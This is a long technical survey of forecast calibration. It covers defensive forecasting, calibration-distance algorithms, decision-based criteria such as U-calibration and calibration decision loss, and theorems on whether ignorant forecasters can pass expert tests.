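The distance is harder to determine for independent cases from a fixed population. A program has to give patients with identical files the same forecast, so the nearest calibrated program depends on what the files contain, which a judge who sees only forecasts and outcomes doesn't know. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore also describes an upper distance, the largest compatible with the forecasts and outcomes. Per case, it is at most four times the square root of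 the lower distance, so a lower distance of 0.0001 allows an upper distance of up to 0.04. This problem doesn't arise in a sequence, because the judge may change each day's forecast separately.

### Defensive forecasting

A forecaster who knows how a sceptic will bet can prevent the sceptic from winning. Suppose that each morning the sceptic announces a function S(p), the stake for every possible forecast p, and receives S(p)(y − p) once the outcome y is known. A positive stake is a bet on rain and a negative one is a bet on a dry day. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), proved that if S is continuous, Forecaster always has a safe reply:

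- If S is zero somewhere, announce that value. The sceptic then stakes nothing.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 100%. The sceptic bets on rain but can't win, because y − 1 is never positive.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0%. The sceptic bets on a dry day and again can't win.

The sceptic's capital never grows, even if Nature chooses the outcome after seeing the forecast. The guarantee therefore holds for a traffic forecast that drivers read before choosing their routes, a case that no guarantee of ordinary calibration can cover.

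Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, a tutorial, present the method as a way of correcting past errors. In the simplest case, Forecaster tracks only the total error so far, $E_t=\sum_{s\le t}(y_s-p_s)$. Its square changes as follows:

$$E_T^2=E_{T-1}^2+2E_{T-1}(y_T-p_T)+(y_T-p_T)^2.$$

The forecaster announces 100% if the total error so far (outcomes minus forecasts) is positive and 0% otherwise. When the square of the new total is expanded, the middle term is twice the product of the old total and the day's error, which is never positive under this rule. The last term, the square of the day's error, is at most 1. The square of the total therefore grows by at most 1 per day, and the total error after T days is at most √T in absolute value.

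Suppose the weather is wet, wet, dry, wet, dry. The forecasts are 0%, 100%, 100%, 0% and 100%, and the total error after each day is 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. After the first day, each forecast repeats the previous day's outcome. The total error equals the latest outcome, so it never exceeds 1, which is much better than the proof guarantees. Vovk points out in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* that starting with a forecast of 50% keeps the size of the total error at exactly 1/2. With true probabilities, the total error typically grows like √T, and Vovk found it puzzling that invented forecasts can do better.

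### Correcting errors near each forecast

To be calibrated near every value, and not just on average, Forecaster should compare each possible forecast mainly with similar forecasts from the past. Let K(p, p′) be a continuous measure of the similarity of two forecasts, and define

$$S_t(p)=\sum_{s<t}K(p,p_s)\,(y_s-p_s).$$

If it has rained too often after forecasts similar to p, then $S_t(p)$ is positive. Each day Forecaster does the following:

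1. If $S_t(1)\ge0$, announce 100%.
2. Otherwise, if $S_t(0)\le0$, announce 0%.
3. Otherwise, $S_t$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between. Find that point by repeatedly halving the interval, and announce it.

The proof is almost the same as before. Suitable similarity measures can be written as K(p, p′) = Φ(p)·Φ(p′), where Φ(p) is a list of numbers, possibly an infinite one. Let $V_T$ be the sum of the lists Φ(p_t), each multiplied by that day's error. Then

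$$|V_T|^2=|V_{T-1}|^2+2(y_T-p_T)\,S_T(p_T)+(y_T-p_T)^2K(p_T,p_T).$$

The middle term is again never positive, so $|V_T|^2$ is at most MT, where M is the largest value of K(p, p). For a weight function f(p) = v·Φ(p), the weighted total of errors is v·$V_T$, which is at most |v|√(MT).

Vovk uses

$$K(p,p')=\tfrac12\min(p,p')^2+\tfrac12\min(1-p,1-p')^2+\tfrac56,$$

for which M is 4/3. Every weight function that the smooth calibration error allows has |v| ≤ √2. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most √(8T/3), or about 1,630 over a million days. A refinement by Vovk, which pulls the forecasts slightly towards 50%, halves this bound.

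### What happens to the sequence that defeats every deterministic method

These forecasts involve no randomness, so Nature can still make it rain exactly on days when the forecast is below one half. We can follow the game by hand using the simpler similarity measure K(p, p′) = 1 − |p − p′| and a first forecast of 50%.

| Day | Forecast | Weather | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | dry | −0.50 |
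| 2 | 0% | wet | +1.00 |
| 3 | 50% | dry | −0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | wet | +0.75 |
| 5 | 58% | dry | −0.58 |
| 6 | 36% | wet | +0.64 |
| 7 | 54% | dry | −0.54 |
| 8 | 40% | wet | +0.60 |

On day 2, $S_t$ is negative everywhere, so Forecaster uses the endpoint 0%. On day 4, the two errors at 50% and the one at 0% give $S_t(p)=(1-p)-(1-|p-0.5|)$. Below 50% this equals 0.5 − 2p, which is zero at 25%.

Nature still wins by the old measure, with a calibration error of 5.1 after eight days. But the smooth calibration error is only about 1.3, because the forecasts are approaching 50% from both sides. To use Nature's trick, the judge would need a weight of +1 just below 50% and −1 just above it, and a continuous weight function can't change that quickly.

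The judge can show that the forecasts have to approach 50% by using the weights f(p) = 1/2 − p. Against this Nature, each day adds at least half the distance between the forecast and 50% to the weighted total. With Vovk's similarity measure, the distances over a million days therefore add up to at most 2 × 1,630 = 3,260, an average of at most about a third of a percentage point. About half of those days are wet. As Vovk and colleagues observe, anyone who can read the forecasts only to a finite precision will find nothing wrong with them.

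They also tried the method on 1,000 simulated fair coin tosses, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the coin tosses, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, whereas Laplace's rule would still have given about 25% after the last zero. When the ones began, the forecasts rose but stayed near 50% for a while.

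A forecaster who also wants ordinary calibration can add a little randomness at the end. Perdomo and Recht describe a version in which Forecaster computes a defensive forecast and rounds it at random to one of the two nearest values on a grid. With steps of five percentage points, 89% becomes 90% with probability 0.8 and 85% with probability 0.2. The probability of announcing a given grid value then changes continuously with the defensive forecast, so the smooth guarantee applies to that probability. With a suitable grid, the expected calibration error grows more slowly than T, provided Nature can't see the result of the rounding.

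### Almost-One-Step-Ahead

Qiao and Zheng used Hart's minimax argument to prove that some forecaster keeps the expected calibration distance at order √T. Finding that forecaster directly would require solving a game whose size is doubly exponential in T, so they asked for an explicit method. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives one that is deterministic and simple enough to run by hand.

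Their algorithm, Almost-One-Step-Ahead, uses the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. Forecaster announces forecasts and also keeps a private record, which it fills in only after seeing the weather.

1. Find two neighbouring grid values such that, in the private record, it hasn't rained too rarely after the lower one or too often after the higher one. Such a pair always exists, for the same reason as in Foster's algorithm.
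2. Announce either value.
3. If the day is wet, enter it in the private record under the higher value. If it is dry, enter it under the lower value.

The private record is nearly calibrated. A wet day goes to a value that has had at most the right amount of rain, and a dry day goes to a value that has had at least the right amount. Each new error therefore offsets any existing error at that value, and the gap there never exceeds 1. Since there are m + 1 grid values, the record's calibration error is at most m + 1, and so is its calibration distance.

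The announced forecast differs from the private one by at most 1/m per day, which adds up to at most T/m. The calibration distance of the announced forecasts is therefore at most T/m + m + 1. Choosing m = √T gives

$$\mathrm{CalDist}\le2\sqrt T+1.$$

For 10,000 days, the grid consists of whole percentages and the bound is 201, or about 0.02 per day. The bound holds on every sequence, not just on average.

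If Nature uses its usual rule and Forecaster always announces the lower value of the pair, the forecasts can end up at 49% on every wet day and 50% on every dry day. The calibration error then grows by about a half each day. But the private record has 50% for all those days, so changing the 49s to 50s repairs the forecasts. Over 10,000 days, these changes add up to about 50.

Choosing the grid requires knowing T in advance. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) removes this requirement by restarting the algorithm in blocks of doubling length, and the calibration distance is still of order √T.

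### Announcing an interval

In Almost-One-Step-Ahead, Forecaster could announce both neighbouring values and let the judge keep the private record. Gupta and Ramdas had already proposed this rule, in which the forecaster announces two nearby probabilities as the endpoints of a short interval. The judge then uses the endpoint closer to the outcome, which is the upper one on a wet day and the lower one on a dry day.

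Their algorithm looks for a suitable pair in the same way as Foster's but announces both values instead of drawing one. With m grid values and a tolerance of ε = 1/(2m) per day, the cumulative calibration error after T days is at most εT + m, whatever Nature does. If the values are two percentage points apart, m is 50 and ε is 0.01, so the error after 10,000 days is at most 150. The excess over the tolerance never exceeds 50, however long the record. Gupta and Ramdas proved that Nature can force an excess of order √T on forecasters who announce a single number, even if they randomise.

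They argue that "30%, give or take a point" is about as useful to most people as "30%". An interval also has a natural interpretation in betting, where someone may quote slightly different prices for buying and selling the same bet. But the judge is lenient, because the number counted as the forecast depends on the outcome. The rule works only if the intervals have to be short, since otherwise a forecaster could announce "0% to 100%" every day and never make an error.

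### Why fair coins don't force an error of √T

Qiao and Zheng found that fair coin tosses, which force an error of order √T in ordinary calibration, do not force an error that large in the smoothed measures.

Suppose Forecaster says 50% for the first half of a million tosses of a fair coin. The number of heads will typically differ from the number forecast by about 350. If there were too many heads, Forecaster can switch to 50.2%. The surplus then shrinks by 0.002 per toss on average and disappears after about 177,000 tosses. The new forecasts are wrong by 0.002, but the weight at 50.2% differs from the weight at 50% by at most 0.002. The correction therefore adds about 0.002² per toss to the error, or 0.7 in total. Forecaster can repeat the correction on the remaining tosses, and the expected calibration distance at the end is of order $(\log T)^{3/2}$. Qiao and Zheng acknowledge that their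 measure can therefore encourage a forecaster to depart from the true probability.

Nature can make this harder by stopping the coin tosses once the total error is large and then preserving that error, as Qiao and Valiant's Nature does. Forecaster then has to make corrections throughout the game instead of waiting until the end. Because each correction adds so little error, Qiao and Zheng could prove only a lower bound of order $T^{1/3}$. For a million rounds, $T^{1/3}$ is 100, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$.

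### Making corrections expensive

In November 2026, Ji and Gu closed this gap, using proof ideas that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra partly developed under their guidance. Their Nature replaces the fair coin with a chance of rain that follows the total error E:

$$q=\tfrac12+\lambda E,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{4r},\qquad r=\frac{\sqrt T}{3}.$$

If E reaches r or −r, Nature freezes, which means that it keeps repeating the outcome that preserves the error.

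For a million days, r is about 333. If it has rained on 200 more days than forecast, the chance of rain is 65%. To reduce this surplus, Forecaster has to forecast above 65%, say 66%. The judge can detect such corrections with the weights f(p) = 1/2 − p. Forecasting 66% when the truth is 65% adds 0.16 × 0.01, or 0.0016, to the weighted total per day. With a fair coin, the same correction of one percentage point would mean forecasting 51%, which adds only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. In general, the expected addition is

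$$(\tfrac12-p)(q-p)=(q-p)^2+\lambda E\,(p-q).$$

With a fair coin, only the squared term appears. The new term is positive exactly when Forecaster moves the total error back towards zero.

The constant in the lower bound comes from the sum A + (λ/2)E², where A is this weighted total. A correction adds λE(p − q) to A and reduces the expected value of E² by 2E(p − q), apart from a squared term that only helps Nature. These two changes cancel in the sum. The variance of the weather, q(1 − q), still increases the sum by at least (λ/2)q(1 − q) per day on average. Before freezing, q stays between 25% and 75%, so the variance is at least 3/16 and the average daily increase is at least 9/(128√T). The smooth calibration error is at least as large as the sum, because the judge can add |E|/2 to A by raising or lowering all the weights by 1/2, and |E|/2 is at least (λ/2)E².

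Let m be the expected smooth calibration error. Freezing forces an error of at least r, so its probability is at most m/r, or 3m/√T. Nature therefore stays unfrozen for at least T − 3m√T days on average, and

$$m\ge\frac{9}{128\sqrt T}\left(T-3m\sqrt T\right),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m\ge\frac{9}{155}\sqrt T.$$

The bound also holds for an oblivious adversary. Before the first day, Nature simulates the game against the average of Forecaster's possible forecasts, then uses the resulting weather. Randomising can't help Forecaster because, for any fixed weather, the expected score of random forecasts in the proof is at least as high as the score of their average.

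The best possible rate is therefore √T for the smooth calibration error and both distances, whether or not Nature reacts to the forecasts and whether or not Forecaster randomises. Only the constant factors are still unknown. Over a million rounds, the best guarantee is between 58 and about 820 for the smooth calibration error, and between 29 and 2,001 for the calibration distance.

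## Choosing a criterion by the decisions that rest on the forecasts

A forecaster can guarantee error of order √T under the smoothed measures, but not under ordinary calibration error. Whether a judge should accept a smoothed measure, the easier criterion, depends on how people use the forecasts.

### Acting on a calibrated forecast

Suppose that a user's loss is 2 from carrying an umbrella on any day and 9 from getting soaked without one. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 9p. A user who trusts the forecast therefore carries the umbrella whenever 9p is at least 2, so the user's threshold is a forecast of about 22%.

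The user's *swap regret* is the most they could have saved, looking back, with a fixed rule that replaces one action by another, such as "whenever I left the umbrella at home, I should have carried it". If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the swap regret is zero:

1. Take the n days with forecast p. The user did the same thing on all of them.
2. Because the forecasts are calibrated, it rained on pn of these days. Carrying the umbrella on all of them costs 2n, and leaving it at home costs 9pn.
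3. The user carried it exactly when 9p was at least 2, and so chose the cheaper action for these days.
4. The days with an umbrella consist entirely of such groups, so leaving it at home on all of them would have saved nothing. The same holds for the days without one.

The argument works for any costs and any number of actions. Foster and Vohra also observed the converse, that if forecasts are miscalibrated, some possible user has swap regret.

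Having no swap regret is a weak guarantee, because the rule for swapping actions may depend only on the action. If it rains every other day, a constant forecast of 50% leaves the umbrella user with no swap regret, although using the date could halve their loss. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) considers stronger rules, which replace each action with a policy from a chosen class, and adds calibration conditions that also protect users against regret relative to these rules.

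### Equal calibration errors, unequal costs

The forecaster with the hundred-day record said 20% on 60 days, 15 of which were wet, and 70% on the other 40, 26 of which were wet. Suppose a second forecaster said 30% on those same 60 days and 70% on the other 40.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on the 60 drier days | 20% | 30% |
| Calibration error | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
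| Brier score | 0.2060 | 0.2060 |
| User's action on the drier days | leaves umbrella | carries umbrella |
| Cost on the drier days | 15 × 9 = 135 | 60 × 2 = 120 |
| Cost on the 40 wetter days | 80 | 80 |
| Total cost | 215 | 200 |

The first forecaster's user has a swap regret of 15, and the second's has none. But neither forecaster is better for everyone. If the loss from getting soaked were 7 instead of 9, the threshold would be about 29%, and the user's total loss would be 185 with the first forecaster and 200 with the second.

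A miscalibrated forecast value causes this user a loss only if the threshold lies between the forecast and the observed frequency, and that loss is at most 9 times the gap in days. The total loss is therefore at most 9 times the calibration error, and usually much less. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) similarly proved in *U-Calibration* that any user with payoffs between −1 and 1 loses at most four times the calibration error compared with the best fixed action. A small calibration error therefore protects everyone, but many users don't need it.

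A good Brier score doesn't give users the same protection. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half the days are wet, and a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Suppose a user loses 1 by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting soaked. Over a hundred days, a user who follows the forecasts carries the umbrella 50 times and gets soaked 10 times, for a total loss of 150. Carrying it every day would have limited the loss to 100. Kleinberg and colleagues show that every other bounded proper scoring rule has the same weakness, because it gives some thresholds too little weight to protect the users who have them.

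### Protecting every user against a fixed habit

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define the U-calibration error as the largest regret of any user with bounded payoffs, where regret means the amount that the best single action, repeated every day, would have saved:

$$\mathrm{UCal}=\sup_{u}\left[\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,y_t)\right].$$

Here u(a, y) is the payoff from action a when the outcome is y, and $a_t$ is the action that is best if the forecast $p_t$ is right. Any bounded payoff is equivalent to a weighted mixture of single-threshold decisions, like the umbrella decision, so a judge can check all thresholds instead of every possible user and get the answer to within a factor of two.

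Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised forecaster whose expected U-calibration error is of order √T, a rate that no forecaster can achieve for ordinary calibration error. Each user of the forecasts behaves as if running Hedge, a standard method that chooses actions at random, favouring those that have done well so far. Hedge keeps regret against any fixed action to order √T, and the forecaster doesn't need to know any user's payoffs.

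But a forecaster can have a U-calibration error of zero and still be badly calibrated. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 75% chance of rain before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. When half of the days are wet, no user would do better by taking the same action every day than by following the forecasts. Yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 20% carries it every day, although it never rains after a forecast of 25%.

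### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could have gained from replacing each forecast with the frequency that followed it. This equals the largest swap regret of any such user, although an individual user's gain can differ from their swap regret. The user with a threshold of 29% carried an umbrella every day with the second forecaster, so a swap rule couldn't separate the drier days from the wetter ones, but corrected forecasts would have saved 15. The two maximums are equal because they include users who take a different action for every forecast.

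In cumulative terms,

$$\frac{\mathrm{calerr}^2}{T}\;\le\;\mathrm{CDL}\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{calerr}.$$

The gap between these bounds leaves room for a better rate. Suppose a forecaster uses 1,000 evenly spaced values over a million days, each on 1,000 days, and each value is off by about 3.2 percentage points. Every value adds about 32 days to the calibration error, for a total of about 31,600. For a user with a threshold of 22%, only the 63 or so values within 3.2 points of the threshold can cause a loss, and most of those losses are small because the frequency is only slightly on the wrong side of the threshold. The total loss is at most about 1,000 soakings, which is √T.

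Calibration error adds up the noise at all forecast values, but each user is affected only by the noise near their own thresholds. Hu and Wu use this difference to avoid the barrier for ordinary calibration. Their randomised algorithm keeps the gap at each value to about the square root of the number of rounds with that forecast, apart from logarithmic factors and a small rounding error. The expected CDL is then of order √T log T. Fair coin tosses force at least order √T, so the bound can be improved by at most a logarithmic factor. That factor still matters because, if we ignore constants, √T log T is smaller than the best bound for ordinary calibration only after tens of millions of rounds.

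An earlier method, in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024), had a bound that grew with the number of actions available to the user, but the new method's bound does not. If payoffs also vary smoothly enough with the forecast, as the Brier score does, *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2025) reduces the swap regret to about $T^{1/3}$ for all such users at once.

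U-calibration and swap regret differ more when there are more than two outcomes. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) gives the U-calibration rate for K outcomes over T rounds as √(KT), or about 3,300 for eleven outcomes and a million rounds, ignoring constants. Swap regret is harder to control. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) shows that a swap regret bound of $T^{1-\delta}$, with the same δ for any number of outcomes and no dependence on the number of actions, would also be a breakthrough for ordinary calibration.

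Both criteria require randomness, because Nature's usual rule against a deterministic forecaster makes a user with a threshold of 50% choose wrongly every day.

### What smooth calibration guarantees to users

The deterministic forecasters of the previous section do not protect this user. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who forecasts a 50.01% chance of rain on every dry day and 49.99% on every wet day, with equal numbers of each. Changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make the record perfectly calibrated, but someone with a threshold of 50% always makes the wrong decision. Almost-One-Step-Ahead can produce much the same pattern.

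The calibration distance changes smoothly with the forecasts, but the user's action can change abruptly. One remedy is for users to respond gradually. Suppose a user's probability of carrying an umbrella rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at 55%. With Hartline, Wu and Yang's forecasts, this user makes the right choice on 49.9% of days, compared with 50% if the forecast were always 50%. Shi, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note in their slides for *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T + 1 Distance to Calibration* that a small calibration distance keeps forecasts trustworthy for users whose payoffs vary gradually in this way. People may not naturally respond this way, however.

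A user with a sharp threshold can get the same effect by adding a random number between −5 and 5 percentage points to each forecast before applying the threshold. Gopalan and colleagues (2026) showed that smooth calibration alone doesn't provide the classic guarantee for decisions, but that adding uniform noise restores a version of it.

More noise distorts the forecasts more, but it better hides the difference between them and nearby calibrated forecasts. If the calibration distance is ε per day, noise of size σ distorts the forecasts by about σ and fails to hide the difference with a probability of about ε/σ. The sum σ + ε/σ is smallest when σ is √ε, so a calibration distance of 0.0001 calls for noise of about one percentage point. Hartline and colleagues proved that suitable noise reduces both the calibration error and the CDL to order √ε per day, and that no method of adjusting the forecasts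 without seeing the outcomes can guarantee a better rate.

The square root weakens the guarantee this approach can give. Since Ji and Gu showed that no forecaster can guarantee a calibration distance below order √T, adding noise can't guarantee a total loss below order $T^{3/4}$, which is about 31,600 over a million days, ignoring constants. Even Foster's algorithm for ordinary calibration has a better rate. A forecaster who expects users to have sharp thresholds should minimise the CDL directly.

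### Estimating the loss from a sample

A judge also has to measure the criterion. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can both protect users who act on exact forecasts and reliably approach zero for a perfectly calibrated predictor as the sample grows. Suppose cases are independent, their true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and a predictor announces those probabilities exactly. No forecast repeats, so in hindsight a rule could replace each forecast with the outcome that followed. A user scored by squared error would then appear to have a regret of at least 1/9 per case, however large the sample.

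They avoid the problem by having users round forecasts to a grid before acting. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), adjusts the grid until its spacing roughly matches the loss measured on it. A user who rounds at random to one of the two nearest grid values, with probabilities that keep the average equal to the original forecast, has a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL. In a sample of T cases, a perfectly calibrated predictor has an average SCDL of order log T/√T, compared with $T^{-1/3}$ for ordinary binned calibration error and $T^{-1/4}$ for the square root of the smooth calibration error. Because of the logarithm, the advantage over binning again appears only in large samples, but in most of their experiments Bairaktari and colleagues found that estimates of SCDL varied less than those of other measures.

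### Matching the criterion to the users

If the judge knows the user, the simplest criterion is the loss from that user's decisions. To also rule out swap regret, the judge can require decision calibration, which compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain separately for each action. The user carries an umbrella only when the forecast is at least 22%, so the average forecast on those days is at least 22%. If the frequency of rain matches that average, it is also at least 22%, and carrying the umbrella was right. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for every member of a known set of users.

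| Who uses the forecasts | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|
| One known user | Cost of that user's decisions, with decision calibration to rule out swap regret |
| Many unknown users who would otherwise follow a fixed habit | U-calibration |
| Many unknown users who act on exact forecasts | Calibration decision loss |
| Many unknown users who respond gradually or add noise | Smooth calibration error or calibration distance |
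| The public, with no stated use | Ordinary calibration of rounded forecasts |

For a public forecast, the service can round the probabilities itself and publish only multiples of 10%. Calibration at those eleven values protects everyone who acts on the published number, whatever their threshold, and people can still read "30%" as a frequency. Each value also comes up often enough to check. Over 10,000 days, chance alone adds at most about 170 days to the calibration error on average, or 0.017 per day. However, users lose distinctions smaller than ten percentage points.

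Calibration in any of these forms doesn't show whether the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, so the judge should also compare Brier scores.

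## Telling knowledge from skill at passing the test

Foster's algorithm keeps the calibration error small on every sequence of outcomes, so a weather service that hired anyone with a well-calibrated record could hire someone who knew nothing about the weather. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the study of this problem "strategic hypothesis testing".

In this literature, a test is a procedure that passes or fails a forecaster based on their record and that, with high probability, passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. A test is manipulable if a forecaster who knows nothing about how outcomes are generated can pass it with high probability on every sequence of outcomes. Foster and Vohra's theorem shows that the calibration test is manipulable, so the obvious remedy is a stricter test.

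Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, shows that a stricter procedure can easily fail too. Suppose the judge passes a forecaster only if they gave the observed ten-day record a higher probability than a benchmark did, say a fair coin. The benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible records a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster picks one record at random, treats it as impossible, and gives each of the others 1/1,023. This forecaster fails only if the excluded record occurs, which has a probability of 1/1,024 whatever the weather, as long as the weather doesn't depend on the forecaster's choice. Their first daily forecast is 49.95% or 50.05%, and once the weather departs from the excluded record, every forecast is 50%, the same as the benchmark's. A forecaster who knows that the weather follows a fair coin fails, because they give the observed record the same probability as the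 benchmark.

### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the trouble is general. Take any test that gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and passes true probabilities with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then for any δ above zero, an ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability of at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence. The proof has the same structure as Hart's proof of calibration:

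1. Nature chooses a probability distribution over records, Forecaster chooses a way of forecasting, and Forecaster's payoff is the probability of passing.
2. If Nature has to reveal its distribution first, Forecaster announces the true probabilities. The test accepts the truth, so Forecaster passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
3. By a minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953, Forecaster then has a single randomised strategy that does almost as well against every distribution, without knowing which one Nature chose.
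4. A fixed sequence is a distribution that gives that sequence a probability of 1, so the strategy works on every sequence.

A judge can add any checks, such as ones on odd days, days after rain or the length of wet spells, but as long as true probabilities still pass 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can pass almost 95% of the time. The forecaster's strategy depends on the test, and the proof doesn't give a practical way to find that strategy.

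Other results show that several apparent remedies fail. Lehrer's forecaster can pass a secret, randomly drawn calibration check with probability 1, even without randomising, if they know the odds of each check being drawn, as Shmaya (2008) explains in *Many inspections are manipulable*. Shmaya also proved that waiting for ever instead of setting a deadline doesn't help a judge who sees only the outcomes and each day's forecast for that day. The theorem covers all "Borel" tests, a class that includes every rule a judge is likely to write down.

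A judge could also ask what the forecaster would have said if the weather had been different. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can still pass such a test if the judge must make any rejection at a finite time, using only the forecasts for days up to then. But no strategy can pass all tests at once, so the forecaster has to know the test, or at least the odds with which the judge will choose it.

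### Demanding a complete theory

The judge can do better by requiring more than daily forecasts: before the first day, the forecaster must announce a complete theory, meaning a probability distribution over infinite sequences of weather. The theory determines what the forecaster would say after any history. Dekel and Feinberg proved in 2006 that some test of such theories can't be manipulated, but they assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test without that assumption in *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009).

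Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, presents the central idea with white and black swans. With wet and dry days instead, the test works like this:

1. The judge finds the smallest n for which the theory gives a probability below 5% to the event that the first n days are all wet but a dry day comes later.
2. The judge rejects the theory if that event happens, and accepts it otherwise.

A true theory fails less than 5% of the time. For a theory that gives every day a 50% chance of rain, n is 5, because five wet days in a row have a probability of about 3%. If the theory gives every day a 99% chance, n is 299. If it says rain is certain every day, n is 0, and any dry day refutes it.

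An ignorant forecaster who chooses among these three theories at random is certain to fail if 299 wet days are followed by a dry one. The same kind of sequence works against any random choice of theory, because if the run of wet days is long enough, the forecaster will very likely have drawn a theory whose n is smaller than the number of wet days. Therefore, no strategy can pass on every sequence.

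This simple version rejects few bad theories. If a forecaster announces a 99.98% chance of rain every day, n is almost 15,000, so the judge can't reject the theory for 41 years, even if it never rains. Olszewski and Sandroni's test uses similar checks for infinitely many sequences, chosen so that every possible finite record is the beginning of one of them. The judge can also combine this test with an ordinary calibration test.

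But even the best test may take a very long time to reject an ignorant forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, proved that for every test and every number of days m, an ignorant forecaster can avoid rejection up to day m with high probability. A judge who must decide by day m faces a deadline, so the minimax argument applies again.

An ignorant forecaster may also be unlikely to fail the test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that such a forecaster fails on a topologically large set of sequences, but a set of this kind can have a probability close to zero. A forecaster who can list a finite number of distributions that might govern the weather can choose theories at random in a way that passes with high probability under each of them. Olszewski and Sandroni therefore claim only that their test can catch an ignorant forecaster, not that it is likely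 to.

The test also requires the probability of a late first dry day to shrink towards zero as n grows. The standard axioms of probability guarantee this, but Pomatto points out that they build in a form of faith in induction. Anyone who gives endless rain any positive probability must become almost certain of it after enough wet days.

### Limiting the forecaster or Nature

Sandroni's theorem assumes that an ignorant forecaster has unlimited computing power. Fortnow and Vohra dropped this assumption and constructed a test that only a forecaster with great computing power could manipulate. For example, a judge could read the first 2,048 outcomes as a binary number. If that number is the product of two primes, and the next 1,024 outcomes spell out the smaller one, the judge fails any forecaster whose forecasts gave those 1,024 outcomes a combined probability below 5%.

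A forecaster who gives the true probabilities fails this test less than 5% of the time, because events with a low true probability rarely happen. An ignorant forecaster must find the prime factors to pass on every sequence, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for numbers of this size. But the test is weak for ordinary weather, which doesn't involve factoring problems, so a forecaster could pass without knowing anything about rain.

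The judge can instead assume something about Nature. Suppose everyone knows that the days are independent and have the same chance of rain, and the forecaster must announce that chance in advance. The judge waits 1,000 days and passes the forecaster if the number of wet days is within 50 of the number expected from the announced chance. Someone who knows the true chance passes more than 99% of the time. Now suppose the forecaster is ignorant of the chance and Nature draws it uniformly between 0 and 1. Every number of wet days from 0 to 1,000 is then equally likely, so any guess passes with a probability of at most 101/1,001, or about 10%. So however the ignorant forecaster guesses, there is at least one chance of rain for which they pass at most about 10% of the time.

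This works because the forecaster has to name a single coin. If the class of permitted theories also included mixtures of coins, an ignorant forecaster could announce Laplace's rule, which is such a mixture. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that restricting Nature doesn't help when the class is convex (it contains all mixtures of its members) and compact (roughly, it also contains their limits).

Pomatto proved that a class is testable exactly when some prior over the class has an average prediction that is far from every member of the class. For coins, Laplace's rule is such an average, so the judge can use it as the benchmark and pass a forecaster who gave the observed record a higher probability than the rule did. The ignorant forecaster beat this kind of test earlier by excluding one record, but can't do so here because "a fair coin, except for one record" isn't a coin. Pomatto also proved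 that, for a given length of record and a given risk of failing a true expert, no test is harder to manipulate than the best likelihood-ratio test.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Sandroni's theorem concerns a judge who tests one forecaster alone. With two forecasters, the judge can compare the probabilities they gave to the observed record. Al-Najjar and Weinstein studied this comparison when one of the two knows the truth. According to the summary in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019), either the comparison identifies the informed forecaster or the other's forecasts are close to the informed one's.

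Kavaler and Smorodinsky turn the comparison into a ranking. If the two forecasters assigned probabilities f and g to the outcomes so far, the first forecaster's rank is f/(f + g). Suppose it rains on five days out of ten, and one forecaster said 60% every day while the other said 10%. The ratio of their probabilities is (0.24/0.09)⁵, or about 135, so the first forecaster's rank is 0.993. The higher-ranked forecaster can still be wrong. If the chance of rain is 50% every day, both forecasters are wrong and the judge has only found the better one.

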